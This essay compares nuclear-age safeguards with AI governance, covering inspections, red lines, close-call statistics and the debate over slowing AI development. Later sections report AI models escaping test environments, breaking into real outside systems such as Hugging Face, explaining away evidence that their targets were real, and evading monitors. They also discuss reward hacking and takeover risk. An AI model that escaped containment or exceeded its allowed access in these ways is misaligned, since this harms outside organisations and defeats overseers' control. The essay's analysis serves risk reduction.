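In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can do this because the material is physical, scarce and hard to make. For planning, the agency assumes that a first bomb would take 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and it aims to detect the loss of that much unused material within about a month.

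The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Hatz cites work by Baker, who thinks inspectors could verify limits on AI about as well as nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that outsiders could audit how companies develop the most advanced models. But chips emit no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a limit on chips would soon lose its meaning because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb is roughly fixed. If the computing power required halved every year, a limit would have to fall by 97 per cent in five years to stay as strict.

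The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it has never controlled the American or Russian arsenals. An agency for AI would have to start with the United States and China, because they have the most advanced systems. The inspections under New START, the arms treaty between the United States and Russia, are therefore a closer precedent, and they depended on both governments wanting them.

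In 1946 the United States, which had the leading nuclear programme, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux, another author in Hatz's review, thinks the NPT later succeeded because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and wanted to keep others from getting the bomb. He doubts that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

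Interest in the nuclear model is growing nonetheless. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated much as nuclear weapons are (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Robinson and Üzümcü write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and must do so again. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The same article notes that the agreement American executives signed at a September meeting with Trump relies mainly on self-regulation. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

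### Red lines

A red line is an agreed rule that nobody may build or use a certain kind of AI. It resembles the nuclear taboo, and could restrain governments even without inspections if they expected a violation to cause outrage. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have no general agreement. The closest they have come is a narrow commitment, made publicly by several nuclear powers, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

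The nuclear taboo developed around an unmistakable event that survivors could describe, and AI has had no comparable disaster. Several authors Hatz reviewed consider this a serious obstacle to agreement, though waiting for such a disaster would defeat the purpose of planning ahead.

The nuclear taboo restrains only the use of nuclear weapons, and it never stopped the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. A red line for AI would also have to restrain development, because a taboo on use would come too late if the main danger is that a superintelligence escapes control.

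Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the leading companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. These limits would at least restrain development, but they are a matter of degree, so they lack the clarity that Schelling saw in "no nuclear weapons". A ban on AI systems that do AI research without any human involvement would come closer to that clarity, but a company could keep one person in the process and claim to comply.

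## How much confidence a designed exit from AI danger deserves

Deterrence by sabotage, locks on chips and an inspectorate for AI all borrow from the nuclear age, and their supporters can point to 81 years without a nuclear war. That record is good evidence for such a plan only if design produced the record, the plan shares the features that worked, and people will have time to correct their mistakes. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each condition, and thinks the three are independent, should be only about 34 per cent sure that all of them hold. The plan might have a better chance of working than that, since it could succeed for reasons unrelated to nuclear history.

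### Where the argument could fail

If the great powers avoided nuclear war because they had no wish to fight, or because they were lucky, that record is weak evidence that a plan for AI would work. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, calls deterrence "really prone to failure" in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* and warns against taking the record for granted. An AI plan may still be good, but it needs other evidence.

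Design may also have worked for nuclear weapons for reasons that an AI plan can't copy, for example because engineers could test warhead parts separately. If so, that success would be weak evidence that the AI plan will work.

The United States was slow to fix known nuclear dangers and still avoided catastrophe. It kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after Goldsboro, and began modifying its older bombs eleven years after engineers had found the remedies. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that trial and error is no use against an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, because nobody gets a second try. He put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from AI. If he is roughly right, people could have learned from most nuclear mistakes, but they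 might not be able to learn from an AI mistake.

Ord also studied the Manhattan Project for lessons about AI. Hatz reports that Ord rejects plans that leave safety work until just before somebody builds very powerful AI. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its security, and Ord expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leading team little time for safety work.

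### Twenty close calls or 300

If each close call carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of surviving 20 of them is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. The survivors might well conclude that they had the danger under control, but the chance of surviving 300 is only 5 per cent.

| Risk per close call | Survive 20 | Survive 300 | Survive 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% | 5% | almost 0 |
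| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97% | 74% |

Making each close call ten times safer achieves nothing overall if there are ten times as many.

The table leaves out learning. If people halve the risk after every 20 close calls, their chance of surviving all 300 rises from 5 to about 67 per cent. But if close calls come five times as fast and learning takes just as long, 100 will pass before each improvement, and the chance falls to about 17 per cent.

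AI developers run the same model many times, so even rare failures add up. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. That is one run in 23,500. At that rate, a million tests would produce about 43 cases, few of them carrying anything near a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but someone who ran only 300 tests would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing none.

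### Why luck does not make planning futile

Planning for AI can be worth the effort even if luck decided the outcome of the nuclear age. Halving a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per close call raises the chance of surviving 20 close calls from 82 to 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving 300 from 5 to 22 per cent. Small improvements become nearly worthless only when the odds are terrible. If the risk is 10 per cent per close call, halving it still leaves almost no chance of surviving 300. Even without halving that risk, a plan that reduced the number of close calls to five would give a 59 per cent chance of survival.

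Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, made a related argument about AI. Replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks disaster is almost certain, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He reasoned that it might be easy to make AI systems of roughly human ability do what their developers intend, and that these systems could then outnumber the dangerous ones and help with safety research and monitoring.

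Karnofsky compares poor safety measures to a bednet full of holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. He thinks most human successes look chaotic from close up, including the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear detonations, apart from tests, since 1945. Smallpox is the better example because vaccination clearly caused its eradication, while he leaves open why there have been no such detonations.

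Karnofsky also lists three objections. AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before they have any trustworthy AI to help them. AI systems with human-level ability might already have ambitious goals of their own. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could defeat many safe ones. He thinks each of these is less than 50 per cent likely. But if they were independent and each were 40 per cent likely, the chance of escaping all three would be only 22 per cent. His argument is a good answer to people who are certain of disaster, but he says it shouldn't make anyone relax.

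One reply was that "luck" is too kind a word, because societies haven't become better at repairing the harm done by new technologies such as social media, and a good outcome would require more control than they have now. One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has also weakened. In 2023 the best models had undergone very little reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and can end up rewarding cheating. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies training tasks that a model can cheat on as a disproportionately large cause of misbehaviour.

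### How much slowing down would be enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. Nuclear history supports the claim that choices change the risk, since grounding the armed bombers in 1968 plainly did. It gives less support to the claim that the risk could become very small, because some danger remained after every reform and nobody could measure it.

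Amodei was optimistic before he made his proposals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage and said he believed in "our ability to prevail". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical response, objected that this strategy relied on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute. That is a fair objection to the January essay.

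In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress, partly because AI was speeding up AI research. He argued that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. In a November essay, he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company. The laws would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a new model to make later models more capable. He still opposes a halt, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose or delay great benefits.

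Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would prevent the development of AI that threatens humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland expects this to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so recommends pausing AI research now and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a similar plan in July, which would spread the work over perhaps a decade under a verified agreement.

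Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful management can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The two disagree about systems much more capable than their supervisors, and the nuclear record provides no evidence about such systems.

Experience alone cannot easily meet a demand for proof. Showing that the risk per close call is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 close calls without a disaster, and nobody should want that many. Warhead designers faced the same problem, so they argued from parts they understood. Lifland is in effect asking for a comparable understanding of AI. Nobody knows how long that would take, which is a reason to be wary of any schedule fixed in advance, including a year or two.

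### Whether AI developers learn from close calls

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate harm was limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 700 copies of the models took part in the attack and that OpenAI had missed several chances since late May to notice what they were doing.

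Containment and monitoring had both failed by then. The damage stayed small mainly because the models were pursuing a narrow task and had limited abilities. Amodei argues that a more capable group of models with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Engineers wanted to improve the switch that was the last barrier at Goldsboro, but AI developers are working hard to remove part of the last barrier here, the models' lack of ability.

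OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and nine days later it reported the three incidents with Claude. A testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Claude had been told there was none. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose during a different test. The model exceeded the exercise's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

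In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account as too generous, because the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. One model stopped once it recognised this, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same incident, it usually carried on. They concluded that the good ending may have been luck. AI developers can rerun many of their close calls, which gives them a much better way than historians have to find out how near each one came to disaster, since nobody can rerun the night on B-59 with Arkhipov below deck.

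The AI companies' practical response was fast by nuclear standards. Within weeks, Anthropic had paused some tests and some of its riskier training, installed monitors that can block an action before it happens, and set stricter rules for testing partners. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group. OpenAI had also paused some model work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

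It is less clear that the underlying behaviour has gone. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. In a simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, the chance of at least one such action in ten attempts is about 97 per cent, though nobody knows how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report treats a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one.

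In November Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of caution than of learning from a close call. Lifland's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. That figure leaves out whatever the safety work achieves in the meantime, which may matter more.

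### What the nuclear explanations advise

People who credit deterrence with humanity's survival usually stress the submarines that let a president wait before responding to an alarm. The equivalent for an AI company is enough time to stop and check a model without falling behind its competitors, and few companies have it. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

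The engineers' experience suggests using several barriers that fail for different reasons. Anthropic admits that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one barrier, the setup of the test environment. Adding monitors helps, but one of the new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken assessment that nothing around it was real. Removing the internet connection creates a barrier that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, much as removing a bomb's core prevented a nuclear explosion whatever the crew believed.

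If luck played a large part, developers need to know about every close call, including other companies'. Anthropic might not have found its incidents so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Anthropic cases, but it can't list what companies keep secret. Strategic Air Command officers hid mistakes to protect their careers, and companies may be tempted to hide theirs to avoid worrying investors. Amodei's proposed law would make them disclose serious incidents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could help between governments if both use it.

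The worked example supports having fewer dangerous situations, and so does Mueller's explanation of the long peace, since rivals with less reason to compete will create fewer of them. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The United States could ground its armed bombers without waiting for Moscow because it had missiles in silos and submarines to fall back on. An AI company that stops has no such fallback. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one developer would mainly change who leads (Quartz, 2026), in which case the close calls would happen at its competitors instead.
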